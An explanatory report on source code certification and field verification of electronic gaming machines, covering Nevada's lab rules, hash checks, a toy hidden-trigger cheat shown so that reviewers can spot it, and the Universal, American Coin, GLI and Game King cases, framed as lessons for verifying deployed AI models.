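# Source code certification and field verification of electronic gaming machines, and what they offer for verifying deployed AI models

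## What is certified, and who takes part

An electronic gaming machine, or gaming machine for short, is a slot machine, video poker machine or similar device in which software decides the outcome. The player sees reels or cards but cannot inspect the program behind them. Governments that allow gambling have responded by controlling these machines in two ways. Before a machine can go on sale, a laboratory examines its software and a regulator approves a specific version. Inspectors then visit casinos to check that the machines there run only the approved version. People who use an AI model over the internet are in much the same position as the player, because they see the output but must trust that the model producing it is the one somebody tested.

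### One play of the machine

Inside the cabinet is a fairly ordinary computer. Most machines run on Windows or Unix, with the games as application software on top, according to Toms, in *Empowering Regulators with GAT*, a 2023 paper from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). (GAT is a protocol for checking software on the casino floor.)

A play begins when the player commits a wager. The program takes numbers from a random number generator (RNG), which is hardware or software that produces numbers with the characteristics of randomness, and maps each number to a symbol. Harrigan's *Slot machine structural characteristics* describes a sample machine whose three reels have 22 stopping places each, but whose program draws from 64 numbers per reel. On the first reel, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 all lead to the same double bar, 4 and 5 lead to a blank, 6 leads to a single 7,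 and only 20 and 56 lead to a double 7, the best symbol. If the draws for the three reels are 20, 19 and 57, the machine's tables map each one to a double 7. The program then checks the combination against its pay table and awards 500 credits for a one-coin bet or 6,000 for a three-coin bet.

The reels only display a result that the choice of number has already determined, as the historian Cristina Turdean explains in *Reimagining a Gambling Technology*. They also do not show the odds. On Harrigan's machine, three double 7s come up in 12 of the 262,144 possible draws, but a player who counted the symbols on the reels would expect them in 8 of 10,648, about sixteen times the actual chance.

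Finally, the machine must keep a record of play. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to be able to show at least its last ten games, each with the time to the second, the wagers, the credits before and after, and the outcome. The machine also keeps running totals, called meters, for the casino's accounts. Anyone trying to settle a dispute depends on this record, which is awkward because the software under suspicion produced it.

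The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) defines a "control program" as any software, in source or executable code, that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. The definition lists random number generation, mapping, evaluation, payment, the recall of past games, accounting, money transfers with other equipment, error monitoring, the functions that check the software itself, and operating systems designed specifically for gaming machines. It excludes graphics, sound and animation unless the player needs them to understand the game or its outcome.

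A change to the control program counts as a modification and needs fresh approval, but a change to purely decorative artwork does not count as one. The machine's start-up check must still cover data and graphics. Other regulators draw the boundary differently. The definition in *Casino Electronic Gaming Devices and Gaming Systems Minimum Technical Standards*, from Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, also includes the software that connects a machine to the central gaming system and to peripherals.

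### The four parties

The manufacturer writes the software and sells or leases the machines. An independent testing laboratory, a private company on the state's register, tests and certifies them. The regulator approves them. In Nevada, the regulator consists of the Gaming Control Board, whose Chair can approve a machine alone, and the Nevada Gaming Commission above it. The operator, usually a casino, offers the machines for play. All four have something to gain from a bad program, or at least from not checking carefully.

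Manufacturers are tempted to build games that keep people playing. Turdean writes that in the late 1980s the Japanese company Universal took the largest share of the Nevada market within three years of arriving, with machines that had a "near-miss" feature. On losing plays, the program put jackpot symbols on the pay line (the line on which winning combinations count) much more often than chance would have. The machines paid out no more often than other companies' machines. Nevada's commissioners voted 4 to 1 to make Universal change them, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* that the order covered nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines.

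Universal's lawyer replied that every manufacturer did something similar, and there was some truth in this. On the first reel of Harrigan's sample machine, one number stops the reel on the upper double 7 and eight numbers stop it one place away, so that the player sees the symbol just above or below the pay line. A competitor, International Game Technology, admitted to such inducements at the hearing and insisted only that it had never manipulated the pay line itself. The limit of acceptable design was a matter of judgment that no measurement could have settled.

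The operator keeps what players lose, so it gains from any change that cuts the prizes. American Coin, Nevada's fourth-largest slot route operator (a company that places machines at many separate locations), had more than 1,000 machines around Las Vegas. Its programmer, Larry Volk, told the authorities that the company had instructed him to alter the chips in video poker machines so that the largest payout could not occur. According to the *Las Vegas Sun* article *Suspect in slot scam killing still locked up*, 300 machines were allegedly altered. The same newspaper's *Romano contends board didn't reveal evidence* reports that the allegations covered 60 locations from 1986 to 1989. The owners settled in February 1990, giving up their licences and paying $1 million, and a gunman killed Volk later that year.

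Operators are also victims of cheating. Turdean cites losses of $12 million to slot cheats in 1971 alone, and a casino that is careless about who opens its machines mostly harms itself.

Laboratories have a commercial reason to be lenient. Toms lists suppliers, operators and regulators among GLI's clients, and a manufacturer with a launch date will prefer the laboratory that finishes sooner and finds fewer problems, which is why regulators have rules on laboratory independence. Regulators have competing interests too, since they work for governments that collect gambling taxes, and Nevada's regulators have a stated policy of encouraging new gaming technology. Their staff also gain inside knowledge of the machines, and in the 1990s an engineer who had worked for the Nevada Board used that knowledge to rig chips and steal from casinos.

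### Source code, builds and hashes

Programmers write source code, which people can read. One line of a video poker program might amount to "if the hand is a royal flush, pay 4,000 credits". A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into a set of files called the build, which contains the instructions and data a computer uses to run the program. In the build, the figure 4,000 might be stored as two bytes, 15 and 160 (15 × 256 + 160 = 4,000). Reviewers mostly read the source code, although the machine runs only the build.

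An inspector can check whether two builds are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. A toy hash could add up the bytes and keep the last two digits of the sum. The bytes 15 and 160 add up to 175, so the hash is 75. If somebody cuts the prize to 400 credits, the bytes become 1 and 144, which add up to 145. The hash is then 45, and the mismatch reveals the change.

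The toy hash would not stop a competent cheat, who could raise an unused byte elsewhere in the file by 30 to bring the hash back to 75. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make such a compensating change infeasible to find. SHA-1, which is common in this industry, turns a file of any size into 160 bits, written as 40 characters.

The trade calls these hashes "signatures", which misleads people who know the word from cryptography. A cryptographic signature requires a secret key, so it is evidence of who signed the file. A hash requires no key, and anyone who applies the same function to the same file gets the same value. When Toms writes that GLI generates signatures for certified software, he means hashes of the compiled code. A match in the casino shows that the installed and certified files are the same, but not who wrote them or whether they are any good.

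### Two questions

Nearly every procedure in gaming machine regulation helps determine either whether a program is acceptable or whether the program on the casino floor is that same program. Answering one question does not help answer the other.

The Universal and American Coin cases came to a head within about a year of each other and involved opposite problems. Universal's machines ran exactly what the company had written, and the objection was to the program itself, so comparing a machine's chips with the master copy would have found nothing wrong. American Coin's customers were playing a different program from the original poker program, so even the most careful review of the original would have missed the problem. Regulators had anticipated the problem. In 1985 a New Jersey official, whom Turdean quotes, said his agency wanted confidence that "what we are approving is what is actually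 being played on the casino floor".

Reviewers read source code, but the hash is computed from the build, so somebody also has to show that the build came from that code. Otherwise a laboratory could approve fair source code but record the hash of a rigged build, which would then pass every later inspection.

### From reels to servers

Mechanical slot machines were easier to check than electronic ones. Harrigan notes that each symbol on a reel had the same chance of landing on the pay line, so anyone could work out the odds by counting the symbols. Crooked operators rigged machines with pins and plugs inside the case, which an inspector could find by opening it.

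Electromechanical machines followed in the 1960s. In the 1970s James Saxton and his colleagues patented a machine in which a computer chose where the reels would stop. A removable memory chip, an EPROM, held the winning combinations and payouts. Bally's E-1000 of 1980 was one of the first mass-produced machines of this type. In 1984 Inge Telnaes, formerly of Bally, patented the uneven mapping that Harrigan's example uses. This mapping hid the odds, so from then on a regulator who wanted to know them had to examine the program. The first 108 machines of that design, at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, earned twice as much as a similar number of ordinary machines.

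New Jersey settled early on a two-step routine, which Nevada later adopted. New Jersey's laboratory examined a prototype, then compared the prototype's chip with the chip in every machine bound for a casino. Nevada's Board had employed computer experts since the late 1970s, but it founded a separate technical division only in 1987 and adopted its first technical standards in September 1989, in the aftermath of the Universal affair.

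Manufacturers then moved from chips that nobody could rewrite inside the machine to compact discs, flash drives and electronic delivery. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and On-Line Slot Systems*, as amended to January 2005, set different requirements for fixed chips and rewritable storage. For a fixed chip, the machine's self-check had to catch 99.99% of possible media failures, as a precaution against worn or faulty parts. For rewritable storage, the check had to guard against substitution by establishing that every component was an authentic copy of the approved one, with an error rate below 1 in 10³⁸.

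In November 2005 Nevada added rules for server-based games, in which a central computer in the casino can send new programs to machines on the floor. The Board did its own pre-approval testing until July 2012, when private laboratories took over that work, as the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* reported in *Nevada gaming regulator to outsource testing* (2012). The current standards date from a rewrite in February 2026.

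### From submission to withdrawal

In Nevada, a laboratory first checks a new machine against the state's standards. If the machine meets them, the laboratory certifies it, and the manufacturer sends the certification to the Board with its application. The Board's Technology Division then reviews the materials and asks questions, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Fast Track for New Gaming Devices in Nevada*. The Chair may also ask for up to two working machines, which the Board's engineers may take apart at the manufacturer's expense.

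The Chair can allow or require a field test in a casino for up to 180 days, during which the manufacturer may not change the machine without written permission. After evaluating the machine, the Board's own laboratory describes in writing how it works, without taking a position on approval. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct this description and certify it under penalty of perjury. The Chair then approves or refuses the machine, or refers the decision to the full Board and the Commission.

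The manufacturer must keep a record of each machine it ships, with its serial number, approval number and recipient. Inspectors check the software on the casino floor. The operator may not alter how the machine works. Only a licensed manufacturer may modify it, and only with prior written approval. In an emergency, the Chair can orally approve a fix to stop cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer must file the paperwork within 15 days. A manufacturer that learns an approved machine no longer meets the standards must tell the Board within three business days. Anyone who operates an unapproved machine faces disciplinary action under *NRS 463.305* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2020).

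The Chair of the Nevada Gaming Control Board may later revoke an approval if the machine does not work as the manufacturer certified, misreports its transactions or no longer complies with the law. The manufacturer can seek review by the full Board, then the Commission and then the courts, but the revocation stays in force during the Board and Commission reviews.

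## Choosing a test laboratory and keeping it independent

Regulators can arrange testing in several ways. New Jersey employs its own testers. Finland accepts reports from private inspectors whom the gambling company hires. Nevada ran a state laboratory until 2012, but its approval process now starts with a certificate from a private laboratory, whose work the state reviews. Under any of these arrangements, the testers need to be skilled enough to find faults in the software and have no reason to overlook them.

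### State and private testing

The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement runs a laboratory that tests and approves all games and gaming equipment in the state, both online and in casinos. Manufacturers send it the source code, the payback calculations and the hardware, so the people who read the code work for the agency that approves it. The *New Jersey Administrative Code* allows the Division to use a trial in a casino instead of its own tests or in addition to them. Pennsylvania has a similar laboratory with a staff of 16, according to Public Gaming's *Not just fun and games*.

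Although a state laboratory cannot lose a manufacturer's business to a more accommodating competitor, manufacturers can still take new games to other states. New Jersey has dropped its mandatory submission forms to encourage manufacturers to bring their latest products to the state.

Finland's rules on randomness, in force since 1 March 2026, leave the testing to private bodies. According to the Finnish National Police Board's *Random checks in accordance with the Gaming Act* (2026), the licence holder hires and pays an accredited inspection body, then sends its report to the authority. Games that depend on chance cannot start until the authority approves the report. The inspectors read only the source code of the components that generate randomness and the interfaces that call them. For some systems, they may also rely on existing certificates that they judge reliable enough. This arrangement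 costs the state little, but the authority relies mainly on the inspection body's report for its knowledge of the software.

Nevada moved towards private testing in stages. In 2001, when casinos were replacing coins with printed tickets, the Board announced in *Outsourcing of Certain Cashless Wagering System Testing* that it was considering using outside laboratories to check that machines worked with the new ticket systems. A 2011 law opened the rest of the testing to outside laboratories. In Vegas Inc's *Nevada's outsourcing of slot testing likely to benefit manufacturers*, Mark Lipparelli, the Board's chairman at the time and a former executive of the manufacturer Bally, said the state lacked the money to train its staff or hire more experts. In the same article, Marcus Prater of the manufacturers' trade association complained that companies had to "dribble their products through the system"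 because the state laboratory's staff and budget were fixed.

Craig Dalebout, a Board auditor who wrote to legislators as a private citizen, disagreed. He warned that supervising tests instead of performing them would weaken the state's control over the companies, and that skilled people would leave Nevada.

In 2011, Lipparelli planned to hand over routine slot games and keep harder work, such as internet and mobile gambling, in the state laboratory. But the handover in July 2012 also included mobile and internet systems, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Independent Testing Laboratories* (2012). The Board kept only approvals, field trials, casino inspections and emergency requests.

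The Board did give up some information. CasinoVendors' *Gaming labs ready as Net poker nears* (2012) reports that Lipparelli put the failure rate at the state laboratory at 10% to 15%. Under the new system, the Board should in theory receive only products that have already passed. The laboratory's report must describe the problems it found and how the manufacturer resolved them, but a product that fails outright may never reach the Board.

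### Nevada's conditions for a laboratory

To certify gaming machines for Nevada, a laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body assesses whether the staff are competent, whether the equipment and methods suit the tests, whether the records would let someone repeat the work, and how the laboratory manages threats to its impartiality. The assessors do not recheck every product the laboratory has passed, so accreditation does not prove that a given certificate is right.

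Accreditation also applies to particular sites and kinds of test. UKAS (2026), the United Kingdom's accreditation body, accredits GLI's laboratory in Bangor, Wales, to test products including gaming machines and random number generators. Accreditation does not require knowledge of Nevada's law, so the Nevada Gaming Control Board separately requires a laboratory to show that it can test against the state's rules. The applicant laboratory discloses its owners, managers, staff qualifications and test scripts, and pays for the Board's investigation.

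The laboratory must also be independent. Neither it nor its employees, managers, directors or owners may have a financial interest in any company that makes, distributes or operates gaming equipment, even one that does no business in Nevada. They also may not help design, program or manufacture a game for anyone. But the laboratory may sell consulting to the same companies, as long as the advice does not suggest, directly or indirectly, how to design or program a product.

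That condition is hard to apply because Nevada's rule does not specify how much explanation turns a finding into design advice. If a reviewer tells a manufacturer that its random number generator fails because somebody could guess its starting value, the manufacturer knows what to fix, and the reviewer could easily add a little about how to fix it.

The laboratory must also carry out background checks on its staff, and may not give Nevada work to anyone who has, for example, misled the regulators, broken gambling law or lost a gaming licence. Anyone who worked for a manufacturer in the year before joining the laboratory may not test products they worked on there until they have been at the laboratory for a year, though they may test that manufacturer's other products immediately. The laboratory rules set no similar limit on staff who leave to join a manufacturer whose games they have been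 certifying.

The Board controls testing fairly tightly. It must approve a laboratory's test documents and methods before the laboratory uses them, and must approve every revision. Only the laboratory's direct employees may do the testing, unless the Chair agrees otherwise in writing. The laboratory must have their work peer reviewed and must consult the Board about new technology and unclear points of interpretation. It may not rely on another registered laboratory's work on a product the Board has not yet approved, so one laboratory's mistake should not pass unchecked into another's certificate.

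Even when laboratories use uniform methods, one might fail a feature that another knows the Board has exempted from a standard. In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14 and Technical Standards* (2025), the laboratory company BMM Testlabs asked the Board to tell all registered laboratories whenever it waives a standard for associated equipment (systems that work alongside the machines).

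The Board has "immediate and unfettered access" to a laboratory's premises at all times and periodically reviews each laboratory on site. A laboratory must immediately report any attempt by a client to improperly influence it, and any material problem it learns of in a product it has certified.

The Chair can revoke a laboratory's registration, and the Commission can require the laboratory, its owners or any employee to apply for a finding of suitability, which is a formal judgment on fitness to work in the industry. If the Commission finds a laboratory unsuitable, every licensed manufacturer and operator must stop dealing with it immediately, and the products it certified may lose their approval if the reasons for the finding also apply to them. A laboratory cannot avoid these penalties by resigning, because the regulators keep jurisdiction over everything it certified while registered.

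### The manufacturer chooses and pays

Nevada lets the laboratory and its customer agree on the fee, and the Board told manufacturers in a 2012 notice that they could use the laboratory of their choosing. A laboratory is therefore paid by companies whose products it may have to fail, and those companies can take their next game elsewhere. This gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Auditors hired by the AI developers they audit would have the same incentive.

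State policy adds to the pressure for speed. In *NRS 463.670* (2014), the Nevada Legislature declared that the state must balance its interest in inspection against its interest in an industry that can bring games to market "efficiently and expeditiously".

Nevada's safeguards deal well with crude forms of the conflict. A laboratory cannot own shares in its client, help write the game and then certify it, or drop an approved test to please the client. Its staff sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, which should deter lying. This protects less against carelessness, because they swear only to the best of their knowledge and belief.

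The laboratory still has discretion, because approved methods cannot fully determine how long a reviewer spends on strange code or whether an oddity counts as a defect. The laboratory must consult the Board about questionable interpretations, but it first has to decide that an interpretation is questionable. A manufacturer commits an offence if it tries to influence the laboratory improperly, but it can legally choose a different laboratory the next year.

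A manufacturer might also shop around with a single product, withdrawing a game from a laboratory that raises difficulties and submitting it to another. The second laboratory must do its own testing, which offers protection, but the laboratory rules do not require the manufacturer to tell that laboratory or the Board about the earlier submission. Laboratories must keep records of every submission and give the Board whatever it requests, so the Board could find out, but only if it knew to ask.

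Laboratories also sell services besides testing for certification. Gaming Laboratories International's *Customized Casino Solutions CCS Cut Sheet* (2026) offers casinos acceptance testing for new software, computer security assessments, and forensic examinations of machines to explain a malfunction or settle a dispute with a player. So a casino could hire the company that certified a machine to determine whether that machine malfunctioned. Nevada's consulting exception appears to allow much of this business.

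The best remaining protection is the Board's own examination, since its engineers do not depend on the manufacturer for business. How well the examination protects depends on the engineers' skill. Nevada gave up testing partly because it could not afford enough expertise, and it needs much the same expertise to recognise a poor laboratory report. Dalebout's warning about losing skilled people is therefore the most serious of the objections from 2011.

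Some regulators choose the laboratory themselves. Illinois has used competitive bidding, according to a press release from Gaming Laboratories International (GLI, 2019). South Dakota's gambling commission contracts directly with GLI (CasinoVendors, *GLI celebrates 30th anniversary with South Dakota Commission on Gaming*). This gives manufacturers less opportunity to reward a laboratory for leniency, but the regulator may become dependent on the laboratory. South Dakota has relied on GLI for three decades to test its machines and advise it on new technology.

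### A small market and one disciplinary case

There are few laboratories to choose from. The Gambling Commission's *Approved Test Houses* (2026) lists the 14 laboratories that British licensees must choose from when they need outside testing. Only eight may test gaming machines, and they belong to three companies: five to Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), two to BMM and one to Eclipse Compliance Testing. The Illinois Gaming Board's *Independent Testing Laboratories* lists only the same three companies. Gaming Laboratories International (2012) reported that more than 130 of the roughly 455 jurisdictions it served accepted certification letters only from GLI.

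One advantage of having few laboratories is that a manufacturer has few places to look for a lenient one. But it also weakens the regulator's strongest threat, which is to find a laboratory unsuitable. If Nevada found GLI unsuitable, manufacturers would have to end their dealings with it immediately, and the rush to the remaining laboratories would delay new games across the state. A large laboratory can therefore reasonably expect a fine instead.

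Nevada fined GLI in July 2018. GLI had certified a system made by Interblock for use with another company's cashless wagering system, and it admitted the allegation that it had never done the required independent testing. According to Nevada Appeal's *Nevada imposes $150,000 fine on New Jersey company*, the complaint also alleged that GLI had worked with Interblock on many of the system's parts and had failed to check whether the system worked with the cashless one. KNPR (2018) gives the settlement as $125,000 rather than $150,000 and describes GLI as the first laboratory that Nevada's gaming authorities had disciplined.

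GLI certified a product it had not properly tested, even though every relevant safeguard was already in force. It had to meet accreditation requirements, stay out of design work and sign its certificate under penalty of perjury. The larger reported fine comes to about $115 for each of the 1,300 or more employees claimed in Gaming Laboratories International's *Regulators Cut Sheet* (2020). GLI also agreed to let the Board inspect it three times a year, although the Board already had unrestricted access. One case in six years might mean that laboratories rarely break the rules or that regulators rarely catch them.

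Public bodies have failings too. The Nevada engineer who rigged chips in the 1990s worked for the state. In Ontario, auditors examined the gambling regulator's wider oversight but not its laboratory work. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Follow-Up on Value-for-Money Audit* (2022) states that in 2020 the regulator's published performance measures dealt largely with turnaround times and client and staff satisfaction, and that none covered the integrity of gambling. A public agency that reports on its work this way has some of the same reasons to hurry as a private laboratory.

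The Ontario auditors also found that the regulator did not regularly check whether machines in use paid out the required 85%. It left this check to the provincial lottery corporation, which did not pass the figures on to the regulator. The auditors recommended that the regulator monitor actual payouts directly, but by 2022 the regulator had decided not to.

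## Reviewing the source code

A laboratory reviewing a game has to compile the program, run it and put it into whatever state a tester wants to examine, so regulators and laboratories require manufacturers to submit much more than source code.

### What the manufacturer hands over

GLI (2016) requires the manufacturer to submit two identical sets of the chips or discs that hold the software, including the software for the printer, touchscreen and banknote reader. The manufacturer must also send the complete source code, the tools for compiling it, and sheets showing how it calculated the payback percentage (the average share of money wagered that the game returns to players).

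A link map and symbol table show where each routine and variable ended up in the build. A reviewer who finds a variable called "credits" in the source code can then watch that variable in a running machine. A shorter checklist from GLI adds the memory locations of the winning combinations, the RNG, its seed (starting value) and the accounting meters, with instructions for changing the values stored there. On Harrigan's sample machine the top prize comes up about once in 22,000 plays, but a tester who can write to memory can produce it at will and check that the machine pays it correctly.

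The manufacturer also supplies a small program that draws numbers from the game's RNG and saves them for statistical tests. GLI reads this program's source code too, because the test results would not apply to the game if the program drew numbers differently.

Testers also need the hardware. Victoria's gambling regulator, the VGCCC, publishes the *Australian/New Zealand Gaming Machine National Standard* (2025), which other regulators in the two countries share. The standard calls for a complete machine, with extension cables so that testers can run it with the doors open. In Nevada, the Board's engineers may destroy electronic components during their examination.

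Some software comes from outside companies whose licences keep the source code secret. The Australian and New Zealand standard allows this "closed-source" software in a machine, but not for central functions such as generating random numbers, determining prizes, metering or checking the software itself. Regulators may also require an arrangement with the vendor that lets investigators see the code after a fault. Even so, an operating system that no reviewer has read may control the memory where the reviewed code stores its numbers.

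### From the random number to the prize

In Ontario, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* requires a source code reviewer to check that the program protects its critical software and data, follow the code from the RNG to the outcome, account for every other use of the RNG, and look for cheats and redundant code. The reviewer can work for an accredited laboratory or be someone the supplier authorises who was not directly involved in developing the machine. That person could be one of the supplier's own employees, so Ontario requires much less independence than Nevada does.

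A reviewer might start by searching the code for every call to the RNG. A video poker game needs random numbers to shuffle the deck, and perhaps to choose a bonus prize. The Australian and New Zealand standard can require the manufacturer to list every point where the program activates the RNG, updates it or takes a number from it, including in the background between games. The reviewer can compare this list with the search results and ask about any call the manufacturer left out.

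The next step is to check the scaling, which converts the RNG's output into the range the game needs. Suppose the RNG produces whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the game has to pick one of 52 cards, numbered 0 to 51. A careless programmer might divide the RNG's number by 52 and use the remainder as the card number. But 256 is 4 × 52 + 48, so cards 0 to 47 each match five of the RNG's numbers, while cards 48 to 51 each match only four. If those last four cards are the aces, each ace comes up in 4 of 256 draws instead of 1 in 52, which is almost 19% too rarely.

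The RNG in this example could be flawless, so a test of its raw output would not reveal the bias. The bias can be removed by discarding any number above 207 and drawing again, or made negligible by starting from a much larger range. With 32-bit numbers, the same method favours the first 48 cards by only about 1 part in 83 million.

The reviewer then follows the cards through the rest of the program, from the deal to the final hand, the prize, the credit meter and the screen. In Ontario, no routine may modify the outcome along the way or replace the random result. At this stage the reviewer should find any routine like Universal's near-miss feature. The reviewer also checks what other data the code reads, because the size of the bet, the player's history and the machine's recent profits may not influence the random source or its output.

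### A hidden trigger

Here is a simplified video poker program with a cheat in it. The machine accepts bets of one to five coins, and `recent_bets` holds the last five bets.

```
1  play_hand(bet):
2      deck = shuffle(all_cards, RNG)
3      hand = first five cards of deck
4      held = cards the player keeps
5      hand = held + new cards from deck
6      if recent_bets == [1, 1, 3, 1, 5]:
7          hand = ROYAL_FLUSH
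8      recent_bets = last five of (recent_bets + bet)
9      pay(bet, prize_for(hand))
```

Anyone who bets 1, 1, 3, 1 and 5 coins gets a royal flush on the next hand. A tester who always bets the same amount will never trigger the royal flush this way, even over many millions of hands. A tester who varied the bets at random would enter the sequence about once in 3,125 hands and might notice too many royal flushes. But a cheat could instead use one of the nearly 10 million possible sequences of ten bets. If a tester entered that sequence by accident, the screen would show a rare but legal hand.

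Other tests would do little to catch the cheat. It does not change the RNG, so the RNG's output still passes the statistical tests. The payback calculation uses the pay table and the odds of drawing each hand from a fair deck, so it does not account for line 7.

A reader can find the problem without guessing the sequence. Line 7 gives the player a hand that did not come from the deck, line 6 makes the result depend on past bets, and `recent_bets` has no other use in the program. Any of these would be a reason to ask the manufacturer for an explanation.

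A competent cheat would hide the code better, perhaps by putting the trigger in a routine that appears to do accounting. Instead of changing the hand, the code could reset the RNG to a seed the cheat knows. The game would then draw its cards from the RNG normally, but the cheat could predict them. The lottery insider Eddie Tipton wrote code that made draws predictable on certain dates. To find such code, a reviewer has to trace everything that changes the RNG's internal state as well as everything that takes numbers from it.

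### Rules that make code readable

Reviewers are more likely to find a hidden trigger in a program they can follow, and New Zealand made readability a legal requirement. The New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Regulations* (2003) required programmers to comment all source code "in an informative and useful manner" and describe the purpose of every variable where they declared it. The New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Standards* (2004) also required each module of code to include its name, its version, a short description and a record of who changed it, when and why. Reviewers can use that record to understand the code, and investigators can use it to identify who made a change.

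The 2003 rules also required manufacturers to document any redundant code (sections the program does not need) that remained, and suggested using compiler settings to leave such code out of the build. Unused code wastes a reviewer's time, and it is a good place to hide functions that a small change elsewhere can activate. The rules made an exception for versions of a game with different payback percentages, if the manufacturer confined the differences to a few places.

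A comment is the programmer's account of what the code does. A dishonest programmer could label line 6 of the example "restore hand after power failure", which sounds plausible because machines do have to resume interrupted games. The reviewer therefore has to read the code itself and check that it matches the comment.

The 2025 Australian and New Zealand standard requires less. Each module needs a name, a version number and a brief description, and only key variables need a definition. The Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission's *Tasmanian Gaming Machine Standards* (2026) adopt it, and in early 2026 New Zealand consulted on doing the same, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Changes to the gambling equipment minimum standards* (2026). GLI's 2016 requirements include both useful comments and an edit history.

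Regulators can make such demands because programmers can explain the purpose of each line of a game program. An AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set by training, and its developers cannot annotate each one with its purpose.

### When the code changes

Manufacturers revise their programs often, and rereading everything each time would be slow. In Ontario, when a change affects one of the four review topics, AGCO decides case by case whether it needs a new independent review, based on the number and complexity of the changes. The review can be limited to the modifications. AGCO can also order a further review if, for example, the last one was a long time ago.

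GLI requires the new source code for the entire program, along with a description of the changes and the modules they affect. A laboratory that holds both versions can compare them by computer and see every line that differs, whether or not the manufacturer mentioned it. The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires the laboratory's report to identify any modification that the manufacturer did not. If the laboratory makes the comparison carefully, a manufacturer cannot hide an extra change in a routine update.

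The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) also require a plain-text document that explains each change in complete English sentences, using both technical and everyday language. The Board does not accept logs from a version control system, the software programmers use to record their edits. It charges $1,800 per component for the first four hours of reviewing a modification and $200 an hour after that, so it presumably expects to finish many reviews fairly quickly.

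Reading only the differences is reasonable if the old code was sound and will run under the same conditions as before. GLI recognises that the second condition can fail, so it wants to recertify an unchanged RNG if the manufacturer moves it to a different processor or uses it for numbers outside the range already tested. The Australian and New Zealand standard similarly requires testers to evaluate modules in combination, so a laboratory cannot certify a new game on its own and assume that it will work with the existing platform. If the old code was not sound, a review of the differences will probably miss the fault.

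### The sworn description

For a new machine in Nevada, the manufacturer submits a description of the machine and each of its control programs, signed under penalty of perjury, and a report explaining how the machine meets each relevant requirement. The Board's engineers then examine the machine and write an explanation of it, which the manufacturer must correct and swear to. This lets the regulator check that it has understood what it is approving.

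This is useful because a regulator can misread a machine even if no one has lied. If the engineers write that only the cards drawn from the deck determine the hand, a manufacturer that knows about an exception has to disclose it or commit perjury. The Chair can respond to the manufacturer's corrections by ordering more evaluation and up to 60 extra days of field testing. If the machine later turns out not to work as certified, the Chair can revoke its approval without showing that the manufacturer intended to deceive.

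The manufacturer certifies the explanation only to the best of its knowledge, so the procedure cannot reveal a fault the manufacturer has not noticed. The procedure also applies only to new machines. Nevada usually treats a new game on an approved platform as a modification, which skips this step unless the Chair decides the change amounts to a new machine.

### The Game King fault

In September 2002 International Game Technology (IGT) released version 5.0 of the Game King, a machine with many variants of video poker. The program contained a fault that went undetected in both laboratory testing and source code review, at a time when Nevada still did its own testing. IGT carried the fault into later revisions, and it reached 99 programs on thousands of machines worldwide. As far as anyone knows, nobody noticed it until late April 2009.

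John Kane, a heavy gambler, was switching between games at the Fremont casino in Las Vegas when he pressed the button to cash out. The machine showed a jackpot of more than $1,000, although he had not played a new hand. He told an attendant about the mistake, but the attendant thought he was joking and paid him. Kane then called a friend, Andre Nestor, who flew in from Pennsylvania. After seven hours at the machines, they could reproduce the error whenever they wanted.

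The Game King let players choose how much each credit was worth. The fault let them change that value after they had won, as Kevin Poulsen of *Wired* explained in an article quoted in Boing Boing's *Sore losers* (2014). A player bet at, say, $1 a credit until a big win came up, such as a royal flush worth $800. Without cashing out, the player switched to another variant and played until they won something there. When the player then inserted more money, changed the value to $10 a credit, went back to the royal flush and cashed out, the machine awarded $8,000.

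At first the trick failed in every other casino they tried. Then a manager at the Fremont became suspicious and turned off the "double-up" feature, which lets players stake their winnings on one more draw, and the trick stopped working there too. Nestor realised that the fault depended on this feature. An earlier report by Poulsen, quoted by Gruber (2013), explains that the win in the second game was meant to make the machine offer a double-up. Most casinos left the feature off because it was unpopular, but the two men could ask an attendant to enable it, according to a defence motion described in TribLive's *How 2 video poker players hit casinos for $500,000 plus*. They also found that they could collect repeatedly on the same hand, and on hands that other players had left on the screen.

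The casinos noticed the losses before anyone understood the cause. Four machines at the Fremont, which had been earning about $14,500 a month, lost $75,000 in May. On 3 July, the head of surveillance at the Silverton casino saw that Kane's seventh jackpot in an hour and a half showed the same cards as his previous one, and security detained him. Two engineers from the Board arrived on 6 July to examine the machine, which still showed an $8,200 win, according to Reason's *Bug in Video Poker Machine Leads to Federal Hacking Case*.

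The engineers found no sign of tampering with the chips, because the fault was in the approved program. One of the engineers, John Lastusky, took the electronics back to the Board's laboratory and used the surveillance video to reproduce the fault within a few days. IGT told casinos to turn off double-up immediately and began preparing replacement chips, which it had to send by post. Nestor meanwhile kept playing at a Pennsylvania casino until the end of August. He won more than $480,000 in all, and the FBI put Kane's winnings at over $500,000.

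Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Nestor with 698 felony counts, and the federal government took over the case in January 2011. It charged both men with conspiracy and violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors argued that casinos had authorised players to use the machines only within the rules of poker. The defence replied that the men had only pressed buttons they were entitled to press.

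Prosecutors dropped the hacking charges after the judge asked the government to justify them, according to Card Player's *Hacking Charges Dropped Against Two Men Who Allegedly Exploited Bug*. A charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud remained. Both men refused offers of probation in return for testifying against each other, and prosecutors eventually dropped the conspiracy charge too, according to GGB News' *Charges Dropped in Video Poker Glitch*. Pennsylvania authorities had already seized Nestor's winnings and returned them to the casino, but the tax authorities still wanted about $240,000 from him.

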